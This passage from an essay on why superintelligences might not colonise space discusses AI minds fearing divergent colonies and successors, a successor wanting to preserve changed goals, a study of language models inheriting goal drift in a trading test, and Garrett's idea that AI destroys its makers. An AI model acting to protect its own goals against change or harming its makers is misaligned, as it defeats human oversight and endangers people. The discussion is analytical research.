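The claims about conservation, the speed of light and other civilisations are mainly empirical. The speed limit has survived every test so far, and nobody knows how common civilisations are. The claim about conservation is very weak, since physicists know of no way to make an endless supply of usable energy. Without such a supply, a mind has all the instrumental reasons to expand that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Bradbury didn't accept the claim either. He answered that superintelligences compete only for matter and energy, and that both were plentiful for now. If matter and energy were unlimited,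 colonies would have little to fight over, which is presumably why Yudkowsky had to imagine a resource unique to each universe.

The other three claims are about all possible minds, so an argument about one kind of mind can't establish them. The least plausible is that every mind would rather have no offspring than a slightly worse one. A mind that wants paperclips should still want a colony that turns 99 percent of a star into paperclips and the rest into staples. The claims about probes and further break-up are easier to believe, but they too need to hold for minds nobody has yet designed.

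To predict that one particular superintelligence will stay at home, Bradbury only has to show that it would fear its own colonies more than it would value them.

### How copies become strangers

The next day Bradbury offered a mechanism through his story of the two clones, who gather new thoughts faster than they can share them and meet again as strangers. He argued that distant minds have to act on their own. A Mars rover would make very slow progress if it had to ask Houston which way to go at every rock.

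The only use he could see for cloning was to let a superintelligence clear out half of its full memory. The parent would presumably keep the valuable half, so the clone would begin life "handicapped" and might resent its parent. If the parent divided everything equally instead, the clone could become more powerful than the parent.

The grudge is another human reaction that a designed mind might lack. The clone would remember deciding on the division, and if it still wanted what its parent wanted, it would not mind which of them held the better memories. It would mind only if it wanted things for itself in particular.

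Bradbury thought clones would begin as cooperators and probably remain so while there was enough matter for everyone. A family of them could even arrange their orbits around the galaxy to travel together. But he was sure that matter would eventually run short. Superintelligences might then cannibalise their neighbours, or they might adopt a moral rule against it and run more and more slowly instead.

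Bradbury agreed with Yudkowsky that clones would make more clones, though slowly, because each would first have to drift close to a suitable mass of matter. If each mind made one clone every three billion years, the descendants of one mind would need about 110 billion years to fill a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Bradbury thought that minds that plan for billions or trillions of years might still worry about this.

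### When is a colony worth the risk?

A mind should found a colony when

G > C + dH

where G is the expected gain, C is the cost of the mission, d is the chance that the colony's goals diverge, and H is the expected harm to the parent if they do.

Suppose first that a colony can attack its parent. Let everything the parent owns be worth 1 to it, a loyal second star another 1, and the resources used on the mission a millionth. The parent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the colony will diverge, in which case it will be useless to the parent and have a 50 percent chance of destroying it. The expected gain, G, is then 0.9, and the expected loss on the right-hand side is about 0.05, so the parent should found the colony. The same holds for any chance of divergence below about two thirds.

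For a mind that is easier to please, a loyal second star might add only 0.01. Its expected gain is then 0.009 and its expected loss is still 0.05, so it should stay at home unless the chance of divergence is below about 2 percent. Bradbury's fear of rivals therefore makes much more sense for a mind that already has most of what it wants than for one that always wants more.

Now suppose that distance protects both of them. Then H is zero, and if the colony diverges, the parent loses only what the colony would have contributed. Even if the colony is 99 percent certain to diverge, the expected gain is 0.01 for the greedy mind and 0.0001 for the contented one. Both should launch, because each gain is larger than the millionth they still give up for the mission.

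Most colonies belong in this second case if Bradbury was right that whoever already occupies a star system can defeat anyone who arrives later. A parent would then have little to fear from a colony until their stars drifted close together.

Some dangers might cross any distance. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, names self-replicating machines, strange matter and vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone argues that without extremely effective government, one of many independent colonies would almost inevitably set off such a disaster. For example, if a billion colonies each had a one in a trillion chance of doing so every year, the chance of at least one disaster within 1,000 years would be about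 63 percent.

If such disasters are possible, H is everything the parent has, and a contented mind has a strong reason not to found a billion colonies. However, strangers could cause the same disasters even if the mind founded no colonies, so H should count only the harm that a colony adds. An empty star might attract settlers whose goals never resembled the parent's. If hostile strangers are as dangerous as a hostile colony, founding the colony is safer whenever it is less likely to turn hostile than hostile strangers are to arrive. Yudkowsky's hypothesis therefore depends on competitors being rare, but Bradbury had imagined a galaxy with a billion civilisations.

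### Do goals have to drift?

Bradbury's story is about knowledge and doesn't show that d is high. Two copies of a mind that wants as much good chess as possible could spend a billion years apart, one studying openings and the other endgames. When they met, they would have little in common except their goal, but they would have no reason to fight. If their different knowledge led them to disagree about how to use a star, they could exchange evidence on that question without exchanging all their memories.

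They could also compare goals. A full description of a mind's goals might take 10^15 bits, which a link carrying a billion bits per second could transmit in less than two weeks. Trusting the description would be harder, since a copy whose goals had changed could send the old one.

Accidental damage is the easiest kind of drift to prevent. In the simplest error-correcting scheme, a mind stores every bit several times, compares the copies regularly and restores the value that the majority holds. Suppose that each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, and that the mind checks five copies of its 10^15-bit description daily. An error survives only if at least three of the five copies of the same bit flip on the same day. The chance of even one wrong bit in a trillion years is about 0.4 percent, and with seven copies it falls to about one in 8 trillion. These odds hold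 only if the copies fail independently, and a virus or a design fault could damage all of them at once.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly everything human minds can, would let people perfectly preserve detailed descriptions of many different values. They think people could also use it to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. A digital civilisation could start up stored copies of its founders and ask what they think of its latest law, which no nation has ever been able to do.

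The founders would need to understand the question, though. Suppose a colony has orders to create happy people, and after a million years it invents a new kind of mind. Two colonies with identical orders might disagree about whether such minds count as people. A founder fresh from storage would have to learn a great deal before giving an opinion, and the learning might change the founder's views. Colonies could still come to interpret their orders differently even if perfect storage kept the orders from changing.

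Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found that an AI's history can affect its behaviour in this way even when its instructions stay the same. They told language models to maximise the profits of a simulated investment fund, then sent them news and messages that favoured cutting emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, kept to its goal almost perfectly. But when the others took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, some continued its shift towards cutting emissions, although they were still instructed to maximise profits. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in every version of the trading test.

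Some models seemed to have the right goal but did only half of what it required. In a version where the goal switched from cutting emissions to making profits, they put new money into profitable companies but failed to sell the green shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This looks more like a failure to undo earlier decisions than a change of goal.

These results give Bradbury some support, because inheriting a different past was enough to make the same model act differently. But a goal given in a prompt may be much weaker than one a mind has had since its creation, and one model's resistance suggests this kind of drift is avoidable. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested.

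### Making a successor that agrees

A colony would also change deliberately, by redesigning itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI should fear self-improvement even if it never founds a colony. A better AI that it builds may not share its goals, which is the same problem its human makers face.

He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips. It earned the reward in training by bending metal, so it came to value bending metal. It now uses the same rewards to train a more capable successor, which discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The makers would consider this an improvement, but it would be a disaster by the first AI's values. The first AI can't just write its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of parameters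 that no one, including the AI itself, knows how to read.

Salib cites a real example of such a mismatch. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training, there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still gathered every key before opening the last chest, as though it had learned to value the keys themselves.

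An exact copy needs no training, but Salib thinks it might be a rival from the first day. If an AI wants to maximise the metal it bends itself, its copy will want to maximise the metal the copy bends, and the two will compete for metal. He expects such goals to be the default, because training has to reward an AI for what it does itself.

This argument supports Bradbury's conclusion better than Bradbury's own does, because it doesn't require drift or long separation. It also contradicts Yudkowsky's expectation that a designed mind would have no special concern for itself. But the training evidence doesn't show which view is right, because an AI that wants to bend metal itself and an AI that just wants metal bent would behave the same way during training and earn the same rewards. They would behave differently only later, when they had the chance to let a copy do the bending.

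Salib's argument also applies more to early AIs than to the minds Bradbury had in mind. He expects AIs to recognise the danger of a disloyal successor first, learn to improve themselves next, and learn to make loyal successors last. An AI of roughly human ability would therefore prefer to wait until it could make loyal successors, when it could improve itself safely. A seed AI that has become a superintelligence has already replaced itself many times, so if it still has its original goals, it is probably very good at passing them on.

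To keep its colonies from becoming rivals, a superintelligence would need an extremely reliable way to preserve their goals through repeated redesigns. If each redesign has a 99.9 percent chance of preserving a colony's goals, the chance that those goals survive 1,000 redesigns is only 37 percent. A failure would also be hard to reverse because, as Salib wrote in a forum comment, a successor with different goals would want to preserve those instead.

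The mind at home will also go on redesigning itself, so a billion years could change its goals as well as the colony's, although Bradbury compared a colony that changes with a parent that seems to stay the same. If each independently has an even chance of keeping its goals, founding one colony raises the chance that at least one mind keeps them from 50 to 75 percent. It raises the chance that at least one loses them by the same amount. The colony is good insurance if the two are too far apart for a mind that changes to destroy the other, and bad insurance otherwise.

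### Forbidding anyone to leave

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Robin Hanson predicts that a strong world government will probably come to manage economic competition, population growth and changes in people's values. He expects such a government to fear colonies because independent ones could undo this control. They could multiply freely, adopt new values and outcompete industries at home, and their independence would lower the status of the central rulers. Even if the government stopped every other colony from escaping, a single one that escaped and kept spreading could undo that success. Hanson therefore thinks the government might ban colonisation beyond the distance at which it could control colonies. The ban would leave it at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding civilisation, but that risk would be easy to ignore because the meeting might be a billion years away.

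Such a ban, which Bradbury had also thought possible, would be hard to enforce. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) conclude that groups competing in deep space would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand rapidly to claim as many resources as possible. A police ship cannot catch a fugitive that has a head start and the same top speed, so the ban would have to prevent the fugitive from launching.

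Hixson described how people might leave without planning to. Some inhabitants of space habitats with fusion power would move out to the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the Sun, because they had unpopular beliefs or disliked the central government. They would already be living on a starship and would have little reason to do more than refuel. For a ban to have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, the chance of such an escape would have to stay below about one in 9.5 million each year.

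Ćirković mentions a suggestion that compact civilisations might restrain neighbours that tried to build empires, which would provide a second check on expansion. But the compact civilisations would need forces that could operate between the stars, and their governments might worry about losing control of those forces too.

A singleton with no independent citizens could keep a ban on founding colonies much more easily, but it might also need the ban less. To maintain it for a million years, the singleton would have to keep its own goals from drifting for that long, and the same methods should help it build loyal colonies. However, it couldn't supervise them from a distance, because it would learn of a fault in a colony only years later, whereas at home it could find and repair a faulty part of itself within hours.

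### Probes without minds of their own

Bradbury's guard machines were meant to avoid this problem, since a machine that only destroys intruders has no ambitions and can't reconsider its purpose. But if they copy themselves, errors could still change them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) recommends error-correcting codes and a limit on the number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how often human cells can divide. Probes could still fill the galaxy under such a limit, because that takes only a few dozen doublings. A defective line would also die out at the limit, unless the defect had disabled the generation counter.

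If these precautions failed, some probes might start to prey on others. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) models this with the equations that ecologists use for animals, giving each star its own populations of predators and prey that can travel to neighbouring stars. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) argues that the predators could never wipe out the other probes, because they start later and also have to stop to reproduce. If so, the expansion would continue, but the predators could spread back towards home and endanger whoever launched the probes, even if they had no goals of their own.

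Simple machines also lack the judgement to tell an invader from a ship full of refugees, though they can mine, keep watch and shoot. A civilisation that wanted more thinking or more happy people would need minds out there anyway.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending a superintelligent watcher with every probe. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its citizens. A central government on Earth can do these things partly by punishing offenders afterwards, but the paper points out that the distances in space make such punishment far harder.

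A watcher could be much more stable than the colonists around it, because it would keep one narrow job and regularly restart from the same error-corrected copy while they went on learning and redesigning themselves. But the colonists would have millions of years to study a watcher that never changed. The watcher would be safest if technology had already reached its limits before launch, because the colonists could then never become much more capable than it was. A parent that feared rivals would therefore have a good reason to finish its own development before founding any colonies, and to send only simple guards until then.

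## What do the cost of expansion and the silent sky show?

Even a parent that sends only simple guards has to get them to other stars. Leitl thought this would be easy for any civilisation that could build a Matrioshka brain. In September 2002 he suggested that the cloud of hardware around its star could spend part of its time as one giant transmitter, shining light on probes' sails to push them, and he called the resources this would take "chump change".

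A beam of light spreads as it travels, but it spreads less if the transmitter is wider. Infrared light with a wavelength of one micron, sent from a transmitter 1,000 kilometres across, would cover a spot about ten kilometres wide after one light year. With a transmitter as wide as Earth's orbit, the spot could in principle be a few centimetres across. All parts of the transmitter would have to stay synchronised to within a fraction of a wavelength, and gaps between them would waste a lot of light. Beam spread is a serious problem for human engineers but would be a much smaller one for Leitl's civilisation.

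Other list members expected very small ships. In November 2001 Hal Finney posted a passage by the physicist Frank Tipler about ships weighing no more than a kilogram, which would carry simulated people at 90 percent of light speed on a few kilograms of fuel. Even with a perfect matter-antimatter engine, that fuel would only be enough to reach that speed. Stopping as well would take at least 18 kilograms of fuel for every kilogram that arrived.

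Bradbury was less concerned with the engineering than with whether expansion would repay the investment. He thought a distant galaxy could never send back anything useful. He also warned that a small force of replicators might lose to the inhabitants and leave behind "one really annoyed species with a very long memory". Leitl replied that neighbours with comparable technology would absorb a few probes and ask for more, "since those were yummy".

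### Six hours of sunlight

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy still within reach. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can do.

They started with the payload, a machine that can build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. An acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak that makes more acorns, so they thought 30 grams was reasonable for a machine with an AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, the mass of a self-copying machine in a much more conservative design that Robert Freitas published in 1980.

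The payload then has to stop when it arrives. A probe that brakes with a rocket must start with

m₀/m₁ = exp(artanh(v/c)/u)

times the mass of its payload. Here m₀ is the mass of the whole probe, m₁ is the mass of the payload, v is the speed the probe has to lose, c is the speed of light, and u is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust as a fraction of c. For a nuclear fission rocket, u is about 0.04. A probe that arrives at half the speed of light must therefore be about a million times as heavy as its payload, or 31 tonnes for 30 grams.

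Electromagnetic guns or lasers near the Sun would launch the probes, so they wouldn't need fuel to get up to speed. The power would come from a swarm of solar collectors made out of the planet Mercury. Machines would start with one square kilometre of solar panels, use the power to mine the planet, and turn the material into more collectors, which would power faster mining. Even if each batch took five years to process and put into orbit, Mercury would be gone in about 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg took this idea from an unpublished analysis by Bradbury, who saw no reason to make the journey.

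Spare probes are needed because dust could destroy some on the way. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore allowed 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the lower speeds. They calculated how long the Sun would take to power all the launches, assuming that a third of its light became useful energy and that the launchers wasted half of that.

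| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass of each probe (30 g payload) | Galaxies within reach | Sun's output needed, 30 g payload | Sun's output needed, 500-tonne payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
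| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of the universe to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies. Each fission probe would have about as much kinetic energy as humanity uses in nine months. The Sun gives off that much in roughly a millionth of a second.

Slower trips to nearby stars would take far less energy. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers 10-kilogram probes that travel at 1 percent of light speed. If a civilisation sent one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars he counts within 100 light years, their total kinetic energy would be about equal to the energy humanity uses in six hours.

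### What the estimate depends on

The result doesn't depend much on the 30-gram payload. With 500-tonne payloads, the most demanding plan would use all the Sun's output for 11,400 years, or about 1 percent of it for a million years. Even a million years is short compared with the age of a galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies, because both affect the result exponentially. If their fission rocket turned only half as much of its fuel's mass into energy, each probe would need to weigh nearly 10,000 tonnes instead of 31. Launching all the probes would then take almost six days of sunlight instead of half an hour, so the plan would still work. Dust is a bigger problem. At 99 percent of light speed, about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. With ten times as much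 dangerous dust, about 700 trillion would have to set out, although 31 would still be enough for galaxies a tenth as far away.

Our galaxy has much more dust than the space between galaxies, so Armstrong and Sandberg suggested that the probes might have to leave from staging posts roughly ten thousand light years outside it. The probes must also still work after a journey of up to billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg argued that a probe that can lie inert between stars can probably do so between galaxies, but nobody has built a machine that lasts even a million years.

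These figures answer Bradbury's complaint that launching seeds seemed like a lot of work, but not his point about return on investment, which the expansion of the universe makes stronger. A probe travelling at almost the speed of light can reach galaxies from which nothing could ever return to us. Even a radio message could get home only from galaxies within half the maximum distance, which make up one-eighth of those within reach. A mind that wants fuel or information should therefore ignore most of the galaxies it could colonise, but one that wants as many happy people or paperclips as possible has no reason to ignore them.

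### Could we watch a galaxy being rebuilt?

In his first reply about Hoag's Object, Yudkowsky said that probes from an engineered galaxy would reach Earth before the light from its finished form. If the galaxy is 600 million light years away and 120,000 light years across, the width Bradbury gave, and its engineers convert it from one side to the other at almost the speed of light, the work takes about 120,000 years. Probes that leave for Earth when the work begins have that head start over the light from the finished galaxy, and they arrive first if they travel at at least about 0.9998 of light speed.

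The probes would arrive almost six million years after the light if they traveled at 99 percent of light speed, and about 600 million years after it at half light speed. Bradbury objected that replicators might travel at only a tenth of light speed, so people on Earth could see the finished galaxy for about 5.4 billion years before any probes arrived.

A slower conversion would help Yudkowsky's claim. If the engineers took ten million years, probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed would arrive about four million years before the light. The model in Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) includes this delay. He finds that the faster a civilisation spreads and the longer it waits before visibly changing what it has taken, the less time distant observers have to see it before it arrives.

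A simpler calculation shows the effect of speed alone. We can assume that expanding civilisations have started at a steady rate throughout space, and ignore the expansion of the universe. Among those whose first light has reached us, the share that has not yet arrived is then 1 − (v/c)³, where v is their speed and c is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, this share is about 88 percent, so we should expect to see civilisations coming long before they arrive. At 99 percent of light speed, it is only 3 percent. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion, but much weaker evidence against fast expansion that started too far away to have reached us yet.

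### What silence says about motives

Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* lists nine steps from lifeless matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe. They include the first molecule that copies itself, complex cells, sexual reproduction, animals that use tools, the stage humans have reached, and the rapid colonisation of space. Since we see no sign of that colonisation, at least one step must be extremely unlikely. Hanson called whatever stops nearly everything from completing these steps the Great Filter.

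Humans have already passed the filter if it is early, but if it is late, something usually prevents civilisations like ours from spreading. Hanson therefore thought that finding life elsewhere would probably be bad news, since it would suggest that the early steps are easy and the filter is more likely to be late. A late filter could be extinction, but it could also be a loss of interest in space, and a civilisation that stayed at home might live quite well.

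As with the transcension hypothesis, silence supports this last possibility only if civilisations are common and almost none of them expand. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. If one superintelligence had arisen in each of those galaxies by then, each one's chance of sending us a probe would have to be below about one in 3.7 million for there to be an even chance that none had.

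The following table compares several explanations. "Common" means that 10,000 civilisations have arisen close enough for us to see or meet them if they expanded. The starting probabilities are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before looking | Chance of a silent sky | Probability after looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisations are so rare that none is in range | 40% | 1 | 80% |
| They are common, and all turn inward or stay at home | 5% | 1 | 10% |
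| They are common, and all die before they can expand | 5% | 1 | 10% |
| They are common, and each has a 99% chance of staying at home | 20% | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 0 |
| They are common, and each has a 99% chance of dying early | 20% | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | almost 0 |
| They are common, and most expand | 10% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Rarity, universal inward motives and universal early death all predict silence perfectly, so observing a silent sky doubles the probability of each but can't distinguish between them. Someone who started with 40 percent on universal inward motives and 5 percent on rarity would finish with 80 percent on inward motives. Silence does rule out a mere tendency to stay at home, even one that affects 99 percent of civilisations. If Bradbury's arguments about light delay and ungrateful colonies are right, they make such a tendency plausible, but they would explain the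 silence only if they convinced practically every civilisation.

Leitl preferred to explain the silence by rarity because he thought life spreading through space would be impossible to miss. Whether he was right depends on how likely other civilisations were to arise.

### We may well be alone

People often estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors:

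N = R∗ × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations, and R∗ is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the share of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the share of those planets where life begins, the share of planets with life that produce intelligent species, and the share of those species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation remains detectable.

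Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, objected to the usual practice of estimating the number of civilisations from a single best guess for each factor. They gave an example with nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, each star has a one in a billion chance of intelligent life. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the average number of civilisations is the same, but the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time because several factors can be low at once.

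Among the real factors, they were least certain about how easily life begins. Their distribution for that rate had a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, although it was centred on one origin of life per habitable planet. The average number of civilisations per galaxy was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. Before taking the silent sky into account, they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in our galaxy and a 38 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

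Taking it into account raised these probabilities to between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The lowest figures are based only on a search of 1,000 stars that found nothing. The highest come from a model in which every civilisation eventually settles the galaxy, an assumption that anyone who agrees with Bradbury would reject. A version based on searches for galaxy-wide engineering is more useful here. It assumes that such engineering has an even chance of being possible, and that only 1 percent of civilisations would achieve it if it were. That gives a 66 percent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 54 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

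The answer depends mostly on our enormous uncertainty about the origin of life, and a good theory of how life begins could change it in either direction. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion about where the unlikely step lies could fail if we knew the early factors to within seven orders of magnitude. Until then, we don't need a special theory of alien motives to explain why we see nobody.

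### Loud civilisations and quiet ones

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) think expanding civilisations may be common on the largest scales. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes what it controls, lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it, and prevents newcomers like us from arising there.

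They start with a puzzle about timing. If life must pass n very unlikely steps to reach our level, its chance of doing so within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six such steps, life on a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so nearly all advanced life should appear in the distant future. Humans seem to have arrived very early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that this is because grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty regions where a species like ours could appear.

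Their model has three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, and take six as their middle value. To estimate how often grabby civilisations appear, they treat our own date as a typical starting date. The third parameter is expansion speed, which they infer must be very high if such civilisations exist, because we see no huge alien territories in the sky. They conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

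Hanson and colleagues use our date as evidence even though humans haven't started to expand and may never do so. They compare this to standing on an unfamiliar planet and judging that you could jump 1.3 metres, which tells you something about the planet's gravity even if you never jump. Their argument is weaker if nearly all planets around small stars are uninhabitable, because then we may not be early. They reply that life could probably take many paths, some of which would suit those planets.

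The model also allows for quiet civilisations, some of which later become grabby. If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, fewer than about one in 10,000 can ever turn grabby for even one other to have existed in our galaxy at some time. The limit falls to about one in ten million for one to be active here now. For our galaxy to have had other civilisations, nearly all quiet ones would therefore have to prefer staying at home or die out before expanding.

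Olson notes that the more likely civilisations are to turn inward, the better his model of a few rapidly growing regions fits, because inward civilisations leave almost everything to those that expand. He adds that an expanding civilisation could arise by accident if somebody switched on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and it had no reason to stop at the edge of its galaxy.

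### Machines that ignore us, and machines that kill their makers

Two attempts to explain the silence are specifically about AI. *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001), an essay first published on Ray Kurzweil's website, proposes that the galaxy is full of "artilects" (artificial intellects). The copy in Kurzweil's collected writings has no byline, but Hugo de Garis, the AI researcher who coined the word "artilect", probably wrote the essay.

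It assumes that life is common and that intelligent species soon build machines vastly more capable than themselves. These artilects leave their home planets and spread through the universe, partly to look for more advanced artilects. They don't contact us because talking to a biological being would be like a human talking to a rock. The essay also argues that we should expect few radio signals from biological species, because the few centuries between inventing radio astronomy and building artilects are a tiny part of their history. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) similarly argues that accelerating technology shortens the period in which we could detect a civilisation.

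This might explain why we receive no messages, but not why the stars still look natural. People who have no interest in ants still build roads over their nests. If artilects have been spreading for billions of years and want matter or energy, their indifference to us should make them less likely to leave our solar system alone. The essay's argument works only if they are widespread and use almost no matter or energy.

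In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, an astrophysicist at the University of Manchester, suggested that the sky may be silent because AI destroys nearly all technological civilisations before they can settle a second planet. Each might then be able to communicate for only about 100 to 200 years. AI develops faster than space travel, and a civilisation might even need superintelligence to build the settlements that would protect it.

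The obvious objection to Garrett's filter is that a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that we should be able to see what such machines did, and quotes Garrett's remark that they would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration". Garrett takes the absence of star-spanning civilisations as further evidence for his filter. But AI can explain that absence only if the machines nearly always die with their makers or lose interest in expanding. This could happen if an idle machine corrupted its own goals, or if an AI-assisted war also destroyed the machines' factories. Every other explanation that assumes civilisations are common also has to hold in nearly every case.

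Ivliev reports a milder proposal from 2026 by Sergey Popov, who expects civilisations to leave more of their decisions to AI. Popov thinks a rational AI might see no point in expanding across the galaxy if the main reasons were prestige and romance. Ivliev replies that there are other reasons to expand, such as observing other worlds and keeping backups in case of disaster. He expects AI to spread quietly, with small probes and a little local industry, and concludes that probably no old civilisation with this ability has arisen near enough to reach us.

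The first half of his argument makes the second harder to establish. If the probes are small and quiet, we could easily have missed them, since nobody has searched the solar system for dormant 10-kilogram machines. Leitl wrote in 2002 that a few dormant probes might be floating nearby, though he added that he wasn't expecting it.

### Looking for waste heat

A civilisation can avoid sending signals, but the energy it uses eventually becomes heat. If it surrounds a star with collectors, the star should look dimmer in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. Infrared searches therefore also test Bradbury's ideas, because a mind that stayed at home but used much of its star's light would give off as much heat as a colony of the same size.

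The Swedish-led Project Hephaistos searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 its astronomers announced seven candidates, all small red stars that emit more infrared light than expected. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the stars were otherwise normal. The ones whose spectra they examined showed no sign of being young, which counts against leftover dust from planet formation as the source of the extra infrared.

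Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, then used the James Webb Space Telescope to explain two of the candidates. They found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, which the older infrared telescope had blurred together with the star. A Dyson sphere at the right temperature would have looked like a single point even in Webb's images, but these showed the galaxies as separate objects, and the galaxies' spectra placed them billions of light years away. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven candidates.

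The remaining five may turn out the same way. If they do, we can set a limit using a rule that *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies to galaxies. If a search of N objects finds nothing, we can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about 3/N. For five million stars, the limit is about one in 1.7 million, provided the search would have caught every partial sphere. The real limit is weaker because the astronomers had to discard many stars whose infrared light could have had natural causes.

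Searches of whole galaxies cover much more space. The Kardashev scale ranks civilisations by energy use: Type I uses the power available to a planet, Type II that of a star and Type III that of a galaxy. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026) describes an earlier search by Brian Lacki that covered about three million galaxies, some more than two billion light years away, and found no Type III civilisations. By the same rule, fewer than about one galaxy in a million should have one. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) reaches a similar limit for artificial radio emission at the Type III level, at most one in a million moderately large galaxies.

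However, Lacki's limit applies only to galaxies that builders have completely enclosed in very cold material. Other infrared searches could rule out only civilisations that intercepted at least 50 to 80 percent of their galaxy's starlight, because natural dust produces a similar glow. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's stars could have escaped both kinds of search. Light from the furthest galaxies searched also left them about two billion years ago, so builders there could have started since then.

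Inward minds could be even harder to find. Project Hephaistos started with stars that are visible in ordinary light, so it would have missed a star inside a complete shell. A Matrioshka brain with an outer surface at 30 kelvins would shine mostly at wavelengths near 100 microns, but the longest wavelength in that search was 22 microns. A city-state that used 20 terawatts, as humanity does, would be harder still to detect, because its waste heat would be tens of billions of times weaker than the infrared excess of a typical candidate. None of these searches would have found it, even if it orbited Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.
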